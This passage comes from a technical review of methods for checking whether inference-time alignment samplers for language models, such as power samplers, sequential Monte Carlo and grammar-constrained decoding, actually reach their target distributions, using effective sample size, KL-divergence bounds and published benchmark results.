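A third check uses Pareto smoothing, which fits a standard curve for extreme values to the largest weights (the top 94 of 1,000, by the usual rule). The shape of the fitted curve, k-hat, describes how heavy the tail is. When k-hat is above 0.5, the fitted tail implies that the weights have infinite variance, so ordinary importance-sampling estimates are unstable. Smoothed estimates often remain usable up to about 0.7. The ESS and k-hat are not interchangeable. In Tan and colleagues' experiments with bell curves, the same ESS corresponded to quite different values of k-hat depending on whether the target was shifted, narrower or wider than the starting distribution.

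All three checks use only responses that the sampler proposed, so, like importance weighting, they miss any part of the target that the sampler never proposed. In the earlier example, where the base model refuses once in 10,000 responses and the target half the time, a run of soft best-of-100 has a 99% chance of proposing no refusal. The ESS is then 100, its maximum, and k-hat shows no heavy tail. In the other 1% of runs, one refusal gets nearly all the weight and the ESS drops to about 1, so the ESS is lowest in the only runs that sampled the refusing half of the target.

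Repeating the runs helps only if there are enough of them. Biswas and colleagues extend their bound to sequential Monte Carlo and importance sampling, using only the estimate of Z from each independent run. With a long lag, the bound is half the average absolute difference between two runs' estimates, divided by Z. For soft best-of-10 in the two-token example, this gives 0.127, against a true distance of 0.040. In the refusal example, the correct bound is about 0.49, but an auditor who made 20 runs would have an 82% chance of getting 20 identical estimates, which would give a bound of zero.

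Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe the same failure in a search over prompts. For events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, importance sampling often found no prompt that triggered the event and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Their alternative raises the required score in stages, copies the samples that meet it at each stage, and refreshes the copies with a Markov chain. The chain targets a fitted approximation to the distribution of the model's internal activations. The estimate is therefore only as reliable as that approximation, and chains could agree with each other even if the approximation were poor.

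### Practice in text generation

QAlign runs only one chain per prompt. The auditor can compare the two halves of that chain, but this detects only drift. If the chain never leaves one group of responses, its two halves will look alike. Vehtari and colleagues warn that an effective sample size computed from one such chain can be far too high, whereas one computed from several stuck chains is close to the number of separate groups the chains reached.

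The acceptance rate is also easy to misread. Suppose a chain revising 1,000-token responses accepts every change that starts in the last 200 tokens and rejects every earlier one. Its overall acceptance rate is 20%, which looks reasonable, but the first 800 tokens never change. An auditor should break the rate down by where each change starts, and calculate autocorrelation for features of the opening as well as for the reward.

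Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) provide a more thorough example in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. They sampled from tilted versions of an 8-million-parameter model by running parallel chains of 100-token stories, using the same kind of move as QAlign. One set of chains favoured unusually high or low readability scores, and the other favoured unusually high or low log-probability, so some of its targets were power distributions. They ran each chain for 40,000 steps at each tilt strength and discarded the first 10%.

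They dropped all samples at any strength where the Gelman–Rubin statistic reached 1.1. Their formula omits the square root, so this corresponds to an R-hat of about 1.05, or roughly ten independent draws per chain. Among the samples they kept, doubling the number of steps changed most probability estimates only slightly but changed some of the smallest by almost their full size. The chains with the strongest tilt towards high readability scores often got stuck in repetitive text, including one story that repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times. The score was capped at 15, so a diagnostic that tracked only the score could not have distinguished chains stuck on different texts at the cap.

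A paper can also report convergence without stating a target distribution. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) use chains of rewritten texts to study how a model classifies them. At each step, a language model tries to change one concept in the text, such as sensitivity to light in a description of symptoms. The method accepts the rewrite if that concept changed as intended and no more than one or two others did. Otherwise, it allows up to five retries with feedback. The paper calls the procedure "MCMC-inspired" and reports that it converges. Because the acceptance rule is not derived from a stated target distribution, convergence here can mean only that the results stop changing as the chains grow longer.

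## Can the distance to the target be measured?

Chains that agree with one another may have settled on the wrong distribution, and their agreement gives no idea of how far it is from the target. For some samplers, an auditor can measure that distance in nats. The calculation starts from the importance weight of an output y:

w(y) = p0(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/beta) / q(y)

The numerator is the target's probability before division by Z, and q(y) is the probability that the sampler produces y. For a token-level method, anyone who can see each step can compute w.

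If the sampler is exact, every output has the same weight, Z. Two outputs whose weights differ by more than rounding error therefore prove that the sampler is not exact, without knowing Z or running a statistical test. In the two-token example, token-by-token reweighting has a weight of 1.3 for responses that start with A and 2.5 for those that start with B, so one output of each kind is enough. Equal weights don't prove that the sampler is exact, because a sampler that never produces some of the target's responses, but gets the proportions right among the rest, also has equal weights on everything it produces.

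### From weights to divergences

Since w(y) = Z × target(y)/q(y), its logarithm is log Z plus the log ratio of the two distributions. Averaging it over each distribution in turn gives

average of log w over the sampler's outputs = log Z − KL(q || target)

average of log w over draws from the target = log Z + KL(target || q)

The first average is a lower bound on log Z and the second is an upper bound. The gaps between these averages and log Z are the two KL divergences, so an auditor who knows log Z can calculate both.

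Half of the token-by-token outputs start with A and have weight 1.3, and the other half have weight 2.5. The average weight is Z = (1.3 + 2.5)/2 = 1.90, so log Z is 0.642. The average log weight is 0.589 under the sampler and 0.693 under the target, where only 34.2% of responses start with A. The divergence is therefore 0.642 − 0.589 = 0.053 nats from sampler to target and 0.693 − 0.642 = 0.051 nats from target to sampler. About 4,100 outputs would be enough to estimate the sampler's average log weight to within 0.01.

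The sum of the two divergences, 0.103 nats, is the upper bound minus the lower one, so computing it does not require Z. Domke's diagnostic estimates this sum. Z is needed only to split the sum into its two directions, and not even for that when both distributions come with normalised probabilities. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (2026) compares a base model with a deployed variant this way, by adding up the differences in per-token log-probabilities over the base model's completions.

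The upper bound requires exact draws from the target. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, got them by simulating data from a statistical model, as in simulation-based calibration. They knew of no way to get accurate upper bounds for real data. The same method works for text conditioned on a label, and rejection sampling can sometimes supply exact draws for a fixed reward.

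One exact draw is enough to estimate the upper bound, but the estimate is noisy. In the two-token example, it is either 0.262, which is below log Z, or 0.916. The bounds hold on average, and the chance that a single estimate is more than 3 nats on the wrong side of log Z is at most 5%.

### Samplers that choose among candidates

The bounds tighten if the auditor averages the weights of K responses before taking the logarithm. The lower bound uses K responses from the sampler, and the upper bound replaces one of them with an exact draw from the target. With ten token-by-token responses, the bounds on log Z are 0.637 and 0.647, close enough to estimate each of the sampler's two divergences to within about 0.005 nats.

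The same gap measures something else when the sampler itself draws K candidates and returns one in proportion to its weight. Nobody can then compute q(y) for the returned response. Zhao and colleagues get around this by considering the whole run, meaning all the candidates and the final choice, as a single outcome. They compare two ways of generating it:

- The real procedure draws K candidates and picks one.
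- An idealised procedure puts an exact target draw in a random slot, fills the other slots as usual, and returns the exact draw.

For any run, its probability under the idealised procedure divided by its probability under the real one equals the run's average weight divided by Z. The same relation held for a single response, so the gaps are now KL divergences between the two distributions over runs. By the data processing inequality, keeping only the returned response cannot increase a KL divergence. The idealised procedure's response follows the target exactly, so each gap is at least as large as the corresponding KL divergence between the real output distribution and the target. The distance between the two bounds is therefore at least the symmetrised divergence, which is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions.

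Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016), in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, used this kind of argument for Markov chains, and *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) gives a general derivation. Zhao and colleagues add an upper bound for sequential Monte Carlo, where a run also includes every resampling choice. The estimate of Z from a run is the product of the average weights at each step. To estimate the upper bound, the auditor places an exact response in one slot and reveals it one token at a time. Each resampling step keeps at least one copy of this response and may add more, depending on its weight, while the other particles continue as usual.

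In the two-token example with two particles, perfect twists and base-model proposals, the bounds are 0.516 and 0.764. The gap between them is 0.248 nats, while the true symmetrised divergence is 0.151. The gap can safely serve as an upper bound, but it overstates the divergence because it also includes differences in the candidates that the sampler discarded. According to *Sequential Monte Carlo as Approximate Sampling* (2015), the divergences in both directions shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the number of particles.

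The distance to the target can also be measured for a chain that revises finished responses, if the chain introduces the reward gradually. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams use annealed importance sampling, which moves from an easy distribution to the target through a series of intermediate ones. For text, the chain would start from a base-model response and raise 1/beta in small steps, making a few QAlign-style revisions at each step. Each increase multiplies the run's weight by exp(increase × current reward), so no log-probabilities are needed. Running the schedule backwards from an exact target draw gives the upper bound. The result applies only to the gradual procedure, and an ordinary QAlign chain at a fixed beta would need a separate argument.

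### Measurements on small models

Zhao and colleagues tried these tools on two models that were small even by the standards of 2024. TinyStories, with 33 million parameters, generates children's stories, and GPT-2 Medium is a general model from 2019.

Their first experiment tested the bounds themselves. The target was ten-token story openings that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic, and each point on their graphs averaged 20 runs with different exact samples. Plain importance sampling from the base model generally drew no qualifying story. They gave non-qualifying stories a weight of 10^-16 instead of zero to keep the logarithm finite, so the lower bound was about −36 nats. Rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of draws per story, which implies a log Z of around −12 or −13. An auditor with only the lower bound would have seen a stable number that was more than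 20 nats too low.

The two bounds eventually met when samples were proposed from the base model and resampled using learned twists. Including the twists in the proposal made the bounds meet with orders of magnitude fewer particles, and resampling then made no difference.

The second experiment measured samplers that write a response in one pass, so that q is computable. There were three tasks:

- In the toxicity task, TinyStories wrote 20 tokens, weighted by the probability that a classifier would call them toxic.
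- In the sentiment task, GPT-2 Medium continued "I bought this" for ten tokens, weighted by the probability of a one-star review.
- In the infilling task, TinyStories wrote 15 tokens to fit a given ten-token continuation.

The methods differ in how they train the term they add to the base model's log-probabilities. Contrastive twist learning matches the target's distribution of partial responses at every length. FUDGE trains a classifier to predict from a partial response whether the finished text will have the label. Distributional policy gradient (DPG) minimises KL(target || q), where q is the sampler's distribution, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, minimises KL(q || target). The table gives the divergences in nats, first from sampler to target and then from target to sampler.

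| Method | Toxicity | Sentiment | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twists | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.93 / 8.87 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.93 / 19.85 |
| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.27 / 4.90 |
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.37 / 14.07 |

For toxicity and sentiment, Zhao and colleagues estimated log Z from bounds with 500 samples each and used the same value for every method. An error in that value would shift all the figures for a given direction of the KL divergence by the same amount, so the ranking would not change. The averages came from 2,000 sampler outputs and 2,000 exact target samples, with an uncertainty of roughly 0.05 to 0.10 nats, so the toxicity results do not show whether contrastive twists or DPG came closer to the target.

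None of these samplers has been shown to be close to its target. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. In the two-token example, this bound is 0.159 and the true distance is 0.158. But a divergence of 1 nat allows a distance of up to 0.71. To guarantee a distance below 0.05 this way, an auditor would need a divergence of no more than 0.005 nats, which is far below the noise in these measurements.

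### What the asymmetry shows

Suppose a fifth of the target's responses are of one kind, and a sampler produces that kind 1,000 times too rarely but is otherwise correct. The divergence from sampler to target is 0.22 nats, because it is averaged over the sampler's outputs, which almost never include that kind. The divergence from target to sampler is 1.20 nats, because it is averaged over the target's responses, a fifth of which are of that kind. A divergence from target to sampler well above the reverse therefore suggests that the sampler has dropped part of the target, often called a mode.

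PPO shows this pattern on the toxicity task. It has the best figure of any method from sampler to target, but a worse one than contrastive twists or DPG from target to sampler. An auditor who measured only the first direction, which PPO optimises, would have ranked it first. In a shorter infilling task, with two tokens to write and one to match, PPO scored 0.52 and 1.09 while DPG scored 0.16 and 0.14. Part of that difference may come from training, since DPG learned from exact target samples and PPO did not. PPO shows no such asymmetry on the sentiment task, so it tends to drop modes but does not always do so.

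In the main infilling task, the imbalance is reversed for every method. The samplers often produce text that is very unlikely to lead to the given continuation, and the target gives such text almost no probability. Two samplers can therefore have the same symmetrised divergence but quite different faults.

### Later and larger uses

In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied part of this method to Llama, Qwen and Phi models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their targets combine the probabilities that two models, or two prompts, give to a whole response. They measured closeness by the average log estimate of Z, which provides only the lower bound. For a fixed target, this shows whether adding particles improves the bound, but not how far the sampler remains from the target. Higher estimates mostly went with more correct answers when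 the target was the product or the minimum of the two probabilities, but the relation was weak and mostly negative when it was the sum or the maximum.

One of those targets was an equal mixture of two models, so its accuracy had to be the average of theirs. The sampler's accuracy approached that average as Chan and colleagues added particles.

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, tested sequential Monte Carlo in a setting without the usual obstacles to measuring its distance from the target. The base model is a language model with one prompt, and the target is the same model with another prompt. Each exact target draw therefore takes one generation, perfect twists are ratios of known probabilities, and Z is 1. They found that the method's error rose with the quantities in their theory, namely how far the target departs from the base model at each step and how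 inaccurate the twists are.

Their theorem for sequential Monte Carlo requires two million particles to guarantee a total variation distance below 0.1 for 100 tokens, even with perfect twists and a target that at most doubles any next token's probability. Fewer may be enough in practice.

Closeness to the target did not predict success on mathematics problems. On the Math500 benchmark, scoring models with a larger estimated error often gave higher accuracy. Sequential Monte Carlo still beat best-of-32 on most of the problems.

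### A sampler that estimates its own error

Ordinary rejection sampling needs a constant at least as large as every possible weight. Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, proposed quasi-rejection sampling, which works with any constant c. The sampler draws a response from a proposal q that it can score, and accepts it with probability min(1, w/c). Responses with weights above c are always accepted, but that is still not often enough, so they come out too rarely. The accepted responses follow the distribution proportional to

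min(p0(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/beta), c × q(y))

Eikema and colleagues prove that the total variation distance from the target is at most the probability, under the target, that the weight exceeds c. This bound goes to zero as c grows, provided that the proposal can produce everything the target can. Raising c also lowers the acceptance rate.

With token-by-token reweighting as the proposal in the two-token example, c = 2.5 makes the outputs exact at a cost of 1.3 proposals each. With c = 2 the cost falls to 1.2 proposals and the distance rises to 0.052. The theorem's bound in that case is 0.658, too loose to be useful. A direct estimate works much better. The auditor draws many proposals, averages their weights to estimate Z, averages min(w, c) to estimate Z_c, and computes

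distance ≈ half the average of |w/Z − min(w, c)/Z_c|

A provider who used this method could advertise a specific distance along with the target, which few published methods allow.

Eikema and colleagues first tested quasi-rejection sampling on two Poisson distributions, a target with mean 11 and a proposal with mean 10. The weights have no upper limit, so ordinary rejection sampling is impossible, but quasi-rejection sampling got within a distance of 0.0001 of the target while accepting a quarter of its proposals. They then used it to make GPT-2 Small write text containing "Wikileaks", write biographies of scientists, half of them women, and paraphrase sentences. Quality improved steadily as the acceptance rate fell. With similar computation, Markov chains that made local edits produced much worse text.

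The distance estimate uses the proposal's own draws, so, like other importance-sampling estimates, it can miss outputs that the proposal rarely produces. In the earlier example of refusals that the base model almost never writes, a thousand draws from the base model would probably give an estimated distance of zero when the true distance is about 0.5.

### When the measurement fails

When responses are long, a bad estimate of Z can easily look reliable. Suppose that each of 1,000 tokens adds an independent, roughly normal amount to the log weight, with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats. The total then has a standard deviation of 9.5 nats, and log Z is 45 nats above the average log weight. A run that averages 1,000 weights would typically put log Z only about 24 nats above the average log weight, because the rare responses that make up most of Z never appear. Twenty such runs would give a standard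 error of about 0.7 nats, even though their estimate is 21 nats too low. The auditor would then report a divergence from sampler to target of 24 nats instead of 45, which makes the sampler look closer to its target than it is.

Comparing different estimators is an unreliable check. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams note that seemingly very different algorithms can give nearly the same value with high confidence and still be far from the truth. An upper bound reveals the error because it stays far above the lower bound.

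Chatterjee and Diaconis showed that the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the divergence from target to sampler. In the infilling results, DPG's 4.90 nats corresponds to about 130 draws, which fits the fairly tight bounds that Zhao and colleagues obtained from 500. FUDGE's 19.85 nats corresponds to about 400 million. Zhao and colleagues estimated log Z for infilling with the best sampler and used that value for all the others. An auditor can do the same, because Z depends only on the target and any good sampler can help to estimate it.

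Exact samples become harder to obtain as the tilt gets stronger. For the toxicity task, collecting 2,000 took several hours, even though the stories were only 20 tokens long and came from a very small model. When Zhao and colleagues raised the classifier's probability to the tenth power, they had no exact samples and so couldn't compute an upper bound. *Measuring the non-asymptotic convergence of sequential Monte Carlo samplers using probabilistic programming* (2016) replaces the exact samples with output from a separate "gold-standard" sampler, and its bound depends on assumptions about that sampler's accuracy. For text, the natural gold-standard sampler is a much longer run of the same method, but if both runs miss the refusals, the bounds will meet at the wrong value.

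Every version also needs either q(y) or a record of the weights inside each run. The developer of a method has these, as does an auditor with a reference implementation, so the measurements are relevant to link (a). Someone who sees only a service's outputs can compute the numerator of w if they have the base model's probabilities and the reward model, but they also need the average of log q, which is the sampler's negative entropy. Without further assumptions, estimating that average from finished responses requires some responses to repeat, which almost never happens with long text.

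## What have checks of published samplers found?

Outsiders rarely have the access needed to measure how far a service's samples are from its target, but researchers can run published samplers on open models. They have closely examined two kinds. Power samplers are said to draw from the power distribution, and grammar-constrained samplers are said to draw from the base model restricted to text with valid syntax.

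### Three ways to sample from the power distribution

Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning by rewarding correct answers. Some researchers suspect that this mostly raises the probability of solutions that were already likely. If so, sampling from the power distribution should give a similar gain without training. Karan and Du tested this with alpha = 4. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, their sampler raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from 49.8% to 70.6%, compared with 74.0% for reinforcement learning.

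Their sampler is a form of MCMC that generates text in blocks of 192 tokens. It drafts each block at low temperature, then tries ten times to revise it. In each attempt, much like in a QAlign step, it regenerates everything from a random position to the end of the block, then accepts or rejects the result. This process generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

Karan and Du expected more steps to bring the sampler closer to its target, and they found that accuracy stopped improving at about ten. This plateau does not show that the sampler converged, because about 90% of runs would never try to redraw the first token of a 679-token answer, the average length they report on MATH500 with a related model. Most first tokens therefore come straight from low-temperature sampling, which they had proved to be a different distribution from the target.

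*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) avoids the chain by correcting each token's probability. It multiplies each candidate token's low-temperature probability by a factor and renormalises. The factor is the average of p0(completion) raised to the power alpha − 1, over the base model's completions after that token, so it acts as a twist function. In the two-token example with alpha = 2, the factor is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 after A and 0.5 after B, which raises the probability of starting with A from 0.5 to the correct 0.62.

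For long text, Ji and colleagues estimate the factor from M sampled completions for each of the most likely candidates. Dividing one estimate by a sum of others introduces a bias of order 1/M. They reduce this bias to order 1/M² with the jackknife, which recomputes the ratio with one completion left out at a time and combines the results.

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) use particles instead in *Power-SMC*. Each particle draws its next token at temperature 1/alpha, and the sampler multiplies the particle's weight by the sum of the next-token probabilities, each raised to the power alpha. They prove that, among proposals that do not look ahead, only this temperature makes the weight independent of which token the particle drew. The weights still differ between particles because some openings lead to more predictable text than others. In the two-token example, the sums are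 again 0.82 after A and 0.5 after B. The distance from the target falls from 0.121 with one particle to 0.061 with two and about 0.01 with ten.

With 64 particles and alpha = 4, Power-SMC scored 71.5% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B. It took 1.6 times as long as ordinary sampling, while MCMC took 28 times as long.

### What happens at realistic budgets

All three methods are exact with unlimited computation. In October 2026, Talwar and colleagues tested them with the amounts of computation people actually use. They ran MCMC for 400 steps and compared it with a greedy climber, which omits the acceptance rule's correction for how proposals are generated. As alpha rose, the chain behaved increasingly like the climber: it accepted almost only likelier text, then stopped moving.

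A correct chain can also stay at the same text. If two texts differ by 10 nats in base log-probability, the target at alpha = 4 favours the likelier one by 40 nats, so a correct chain would hardly ever move to the less likely one. But 400 steps may be too few to find likelier text elsewhere, and starting chains from very different responses would test that more directly.

Talwar and colleagues say the resemblance arises because the proposal correction matters little at high alpha. That is plausible for proposals drawn at ordinary temperature. But Karan and Du drew proposals at temperature 1/alpha for reasoning tasks, and at that temperature the correction cancels the ratio of target probabilities almost entirely, leaving the ratio of the two texts' step-by-step sums (0.82 against 0.5 in the example). A climber that drops the correction therefore follows a quite different rule.

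Their objection to the sampled completions is easier to verify. At alpha = 4 each completion contributes its probability cubed, so one that is 5 nats likelier than another counts 3.3 million times as much. Completions hundreds of tokens long can differ by far more, so the likeliest one determines the estimate. The jackknife's guarantee applies when M is large enough for the average to settle, and here it isn't. Ji and colleagues also let completions stop early, which narrows the spread but ignores any text after that point.

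Talwar and colleagues ran Power-SMC with 64 particles at alpha = 4 and checked the weights every 64 tokens. Between checks, the effective sample size fell from 64 to about 8, and by the end the particles shared only 6 distinct prefixes. Azizi and colleagues had already reported a similar loss, with about 14 of 64 ancestors typically surviving a resampling. Their partial remedy was to raise alpha gradually over the first 100 tokens, and they found that a longer ramp gives a larger effective sample size at the first check.

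The outputs' base log-probabilities are stronger evidence against the sampler than their shared ancestry. The log-probabilities stayed in a narrow band that barely moved as alpha rose from 1.5 to 4, whereas a working power sampler should shift towards likelier text. However, that comparison used one MATH500 question and one model, and all the audit's runs used one random seed.

Results also depend on whether the samples came from one run or many. Power-SMC returns one response per run, so its output distribution is the spread across independent runs, and particles within a run can look alike even when separate runs differ. Talwar and colleagues used particles from a single run to measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k responses is correct, because independent runs would have taken too much compute. Azizi and colleagues used independent runs, on a different Qwen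 model, and reached about 98% at k = 16, nearly the same as MCMC. They took the match as confirmation that both methods have the same target, but two samplers can be equally diverse even if neither samples from that target.

*Free Lunch Uncertainty* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Heidari Sorkhehdizaj and colleagues, 2026), by a group that overlaps with Power-SMC's developers, measured diversity within runs on 500 MATH500 problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The particles in a run gave on average 2.1 distinct final answers at alpha = 1.5, 1.3 at alpha = 4 and 1.2 at alpha = 8. Low diversity is therefore not limited to one question, but the sampler does respond somewhat to alpha.

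### Does accuracy depend on the target?

Talwar and colleagues also compared Power-SMC with methods that aren't designed to sample from the power distribution. Their best-of-n method draws several low-temperature responses and returns the one with the highest average log-probability per token. A second version generates 16 responses in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely and copies them. The table gives percent accuracy on MATH500 and then on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The last row is for a fine-tuned model described in the next part of this section.

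| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 / 28.6 | 73.1 / 35.9 | 38.9 / 29.1 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 / 31.4 | 75.4 / 35.1 | 41.7 / 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 / 31.9 | 76.9 / 35.8 | 46.6 / 28.0 |
| Best-of-n | 67.2 / 32.2 | 77.0 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.7 |
| Best-of-n with copying | 70.0 / 29.7 | 76.9 / 32.6 | 45.6 / 26.5 |
| Power-RLOO | No result | 78.4 / 41.0 | 43.6 / 29.2 |

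On MATH500, plain best-of-n matched Power-SMC for only one of the three models and trailed by about 3 points for the other two. Azizi and colleagues had found a similar gap, 67.0% against 71.5%, when they picked the likeliest of 64 ordinary draws. Best-of-n with copying came within a point of Power-SMC for every model, but it is nearly the same as Power-SMC without the random selection. On GPQA, plain best-of-n scored within a point of Power-SMC for every model, but with only 198 questions each score is uncertain by about 3 points, so these results are very weak evidence.

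The results do support the narrower conclusion that high accuracy is not evidence that a sampler follows the power distribution. A rule that keeps the most likely partial responses, without targeting any particular distribution, gets about the same MATH500 accuracy as Power-SMC. Karan and Du found that accuracy barely changed once alpha reached 2 and interpreted this as robustness to the choice of alpha, but a sampler whose outputs hardly depend on alpha would give the same result.

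### A closer approximation and much shorter answers

If the samplers miss the power distribution, would hitting it give better answers? To find out, Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned the model towards the target. Their method, Power-RLOO, changes the weights, so it is not inference-time alignment, but it makes q(y) easy to compute. Training minimises

average of [log q(y) − alpha × log p0(y|x)] = KL(q || target) − log Z

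over the model's own outputs. The model starts out as a low-temperature sampler, so the training only has to supply the missing look-ahead.

Because Z is unknown, an auditor can use a fall in this quantity to measure how much closer the model has come to the target, but not how far away it still is. In the two-token example with alpha = 2, low-temperature sampling scores 1.139 and the exact target 1.109, so the true divergence is 0.030 nats. From the 1.139 alone, an auditor could conclude only that the divergence is at most 1.139, since Z cannot exceed 1 when alpha is above 1. For long text, this upper bound is too high to be useful.

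Power-SMC's q(y) is intractable, so no one can compute the same score for it. The claim that Power-RLOO is the better approximation is based largely on the single MATH500 question, where its outputs shifted towards likelier text as alpha rose. Training in this direction of the KL divergence can also drop part of the target, as PPO did in one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

The weights from a Power-SMC run could narrow the uncertainty. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues point out that these weights already provide an estimate of Z, which on average does not exceed the true value. Adding the estimate's logarithm to Power-RLOO's score would give a lower bound on the model's divergence, apart from sampling noise, but not an upper bound.

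The accuracy results were mixed. Power-RLOO had the best score on both tests for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but it trailed Power-SMC by 3 points on MATH500 for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. Talwar and colleagues write that best-of-n beat Power-RLOO on GPQA, but their table shows Power-RLOO ahead for both models. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the answers became too short to be useful, and there was no score to report.

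The collapse follows from the target. Suppose a model gives a particular one-line answer once in a million responses, and otherwise spreads its probability evenly over e^80 long solutions, roughly the number that 400 tokens with 0.2 nats of entropy each would produce. At alpha = 4, the one-line answer has an unnormalised weight of 10^-24, while the long solutions together have a weight of about 10^-104. An exact power sampler would therefore almost always give the one-line answer, whether or not it was correct.

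Talwar and colleagues conclude that the other samplers avoided this problem because they failed to converge. On this view, missing the target made their answers more useful. Chat-tuned models seem to escape the collapse because they were trained to write answers of a reasonable length.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Karan and Du's sampler produced longer answers than the base model, averaging 679 tokens against 600. If the target favours short text for that model too, the length alone was early evidence that the chain had not reached it.

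Software can also forbid short answers, so failure to converge may not be the whole explanation. In *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling*, Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) block the end-of-text token for the first 100 tokens and exclude unlikely tokens throughout. They acknowledge that this makes their target the power distribution over only the text the sampler can reach. An auditor should test against that restricted target, and a provider who advertises the unrestricted one is making a different claim.

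The auditor could also check directly for missing short answers. Z is a sum of positive terms, so it is at least p0(y|x) raised to the power alpha for any single response y. For MATH500 problems of medium difficulty, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues obtained estimates of log Z at alpha = 4 that average about −62. A single response with a base probability above one in six million would contribute more to Z than that entire estimate. The auditor could compute the base probability of a few bare numbers, or of an empty reply. If any of them exceeded that threshold, the particles would have missed most of the unrestricted target.

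### Keeping more of the particles

Ahmadi and colleagues, who include several of Power-SMC's developers, address one of the same problems as the audit. They published their method in September 2026, so it is not a reply to the audit. Ordinary resampling makes all the weights equal, but their rule, Chopthin, lets them differ by a factor of up to 5.83. It splits the heaviest particles, leaves those of medium weight alone, and deletes light ones less often, giving the survivors extra weight to compensate.

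Chopthin resampling increased the average number of distinct final responses from 13.0 to 15.2 with 32 particles, alpha = 2 and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. Chopthin leaves the weighted averages over particles unchanged in expectation, so it does not introduce a new target. But this modest gain in diversity does not show that the returned response is closer to the power distribution. Accuracy sometimes fell when the sampler returned one particle chosen with probability proportional to its weight.

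Voting over distinct responses produced the larger gains, raising accuracy by up to 10.6 points over Power-SMC. Ahmadi and colleagues state that the winner of this vote is not a sample from the power distribution. Like QAlign's voted answers, it should not be tested as a sample from the target distribution.

In *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Emara, Barba da Costa and colleagues (2026) imitate a large model by having a small one draft the text and reweighting the drafts. They acknowledge that their error bounds cover only a single round of drafting, and they leave the error over a whole response as an open question. They report accuracy within 3% of the large model's as evidence of quality, but this is weak evidence that the samples follow the large model's distribution. Their sampler is still much easier to audit than a power sampler, because its target is an ordinary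 language model, which the auditor can run to get exact samples.

### Valid syntax with the wrong distribution

Programs that read a model's output often need it in a strict format, such as JSON or a database script. A grammar is a set of rules that defines which texts are valid in that format. The natural target is the base model restricted to valid text. This is a reward-tilted target with a weight of 1 for valid responses and 0 for the rest, so Z is the chance that the base model produces a valid response.

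The usual method is masking. At each step, the software removes every token that could not lead to a valid text and renormalises the probabilities of the rest. Every finished output is then valid, but masking, like other token-level methods without look-ahead, produces openings in the wrong proportions.

In the two-token example, suppose the grammar forbids only AA. The valid responses AB, BA and BB have base probabilities of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.25, so Z is 0.55 and AB has a probability of 9% under the target. Masking allows either first token, so half of the outputs start with A, and their second token must be B. AB therefore makes up 50% of the outputs, and the total variation distance from the target is 0.409.

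Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, correct this with MCMC. Their chain starts from a response generated with masking and revises it much as QAlign does, but uses masking to generate each new ending. Every state of the chain is therefore valid, and the chain converges to the target. They tried cutting the old response at a uniformly random point, cutting more often where the model is uncertain, and always cutting at the start. In the two-token example, always cutting at the start reduces the distance from 0.409 to 0.184 after one step and 0.008 after five.

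They compared the chains with masking and with ASAp, an earlier method that records which openings have led to invalid text and lowers their probability. ASAp reaches the target eventually but can take thousands of samples. For one task, writing test scripts for the SQLite database, they estimated that ASAp's first 100 samples were further from the target than masking's.

The estimate works as follows. On valid text, the base model's probability is Z times the target's, so

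KL(q || base model) = KL(q || target) − log Z

They approximated q with the output frequencies from 100 runs and calculated the left side. The unknown log Z is the same for every method on a given task, so it does not affect the ranking. After ten steps, on benchmark tasks such as writing logical formulas, the estimated divergence was lower than masking's by an average factor of 2.1 for uniform cuts, 2.4 for cuts at uncertain positions and 5.1 for restarts. It was lower than ASAp's by factors of 4.0, 5.1 and 8.7, respectively.

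Each figure includes the extra −log Z under this formula, so the ratio of two figures is smaller than the ratio of the true divergences. The estimate has a more serious problem when outputs rarely repeat. If all 100 outputs are different, each has a frequency of 1/100, and the estimate becomes the average of −log p0(y|x) minus log 100. It then measures only how likely the outputs are under the base model, so a sampler that produced too much high-probability text would look better than an exact one. The estimate is more reliable on tasks with short outputs that often recur.

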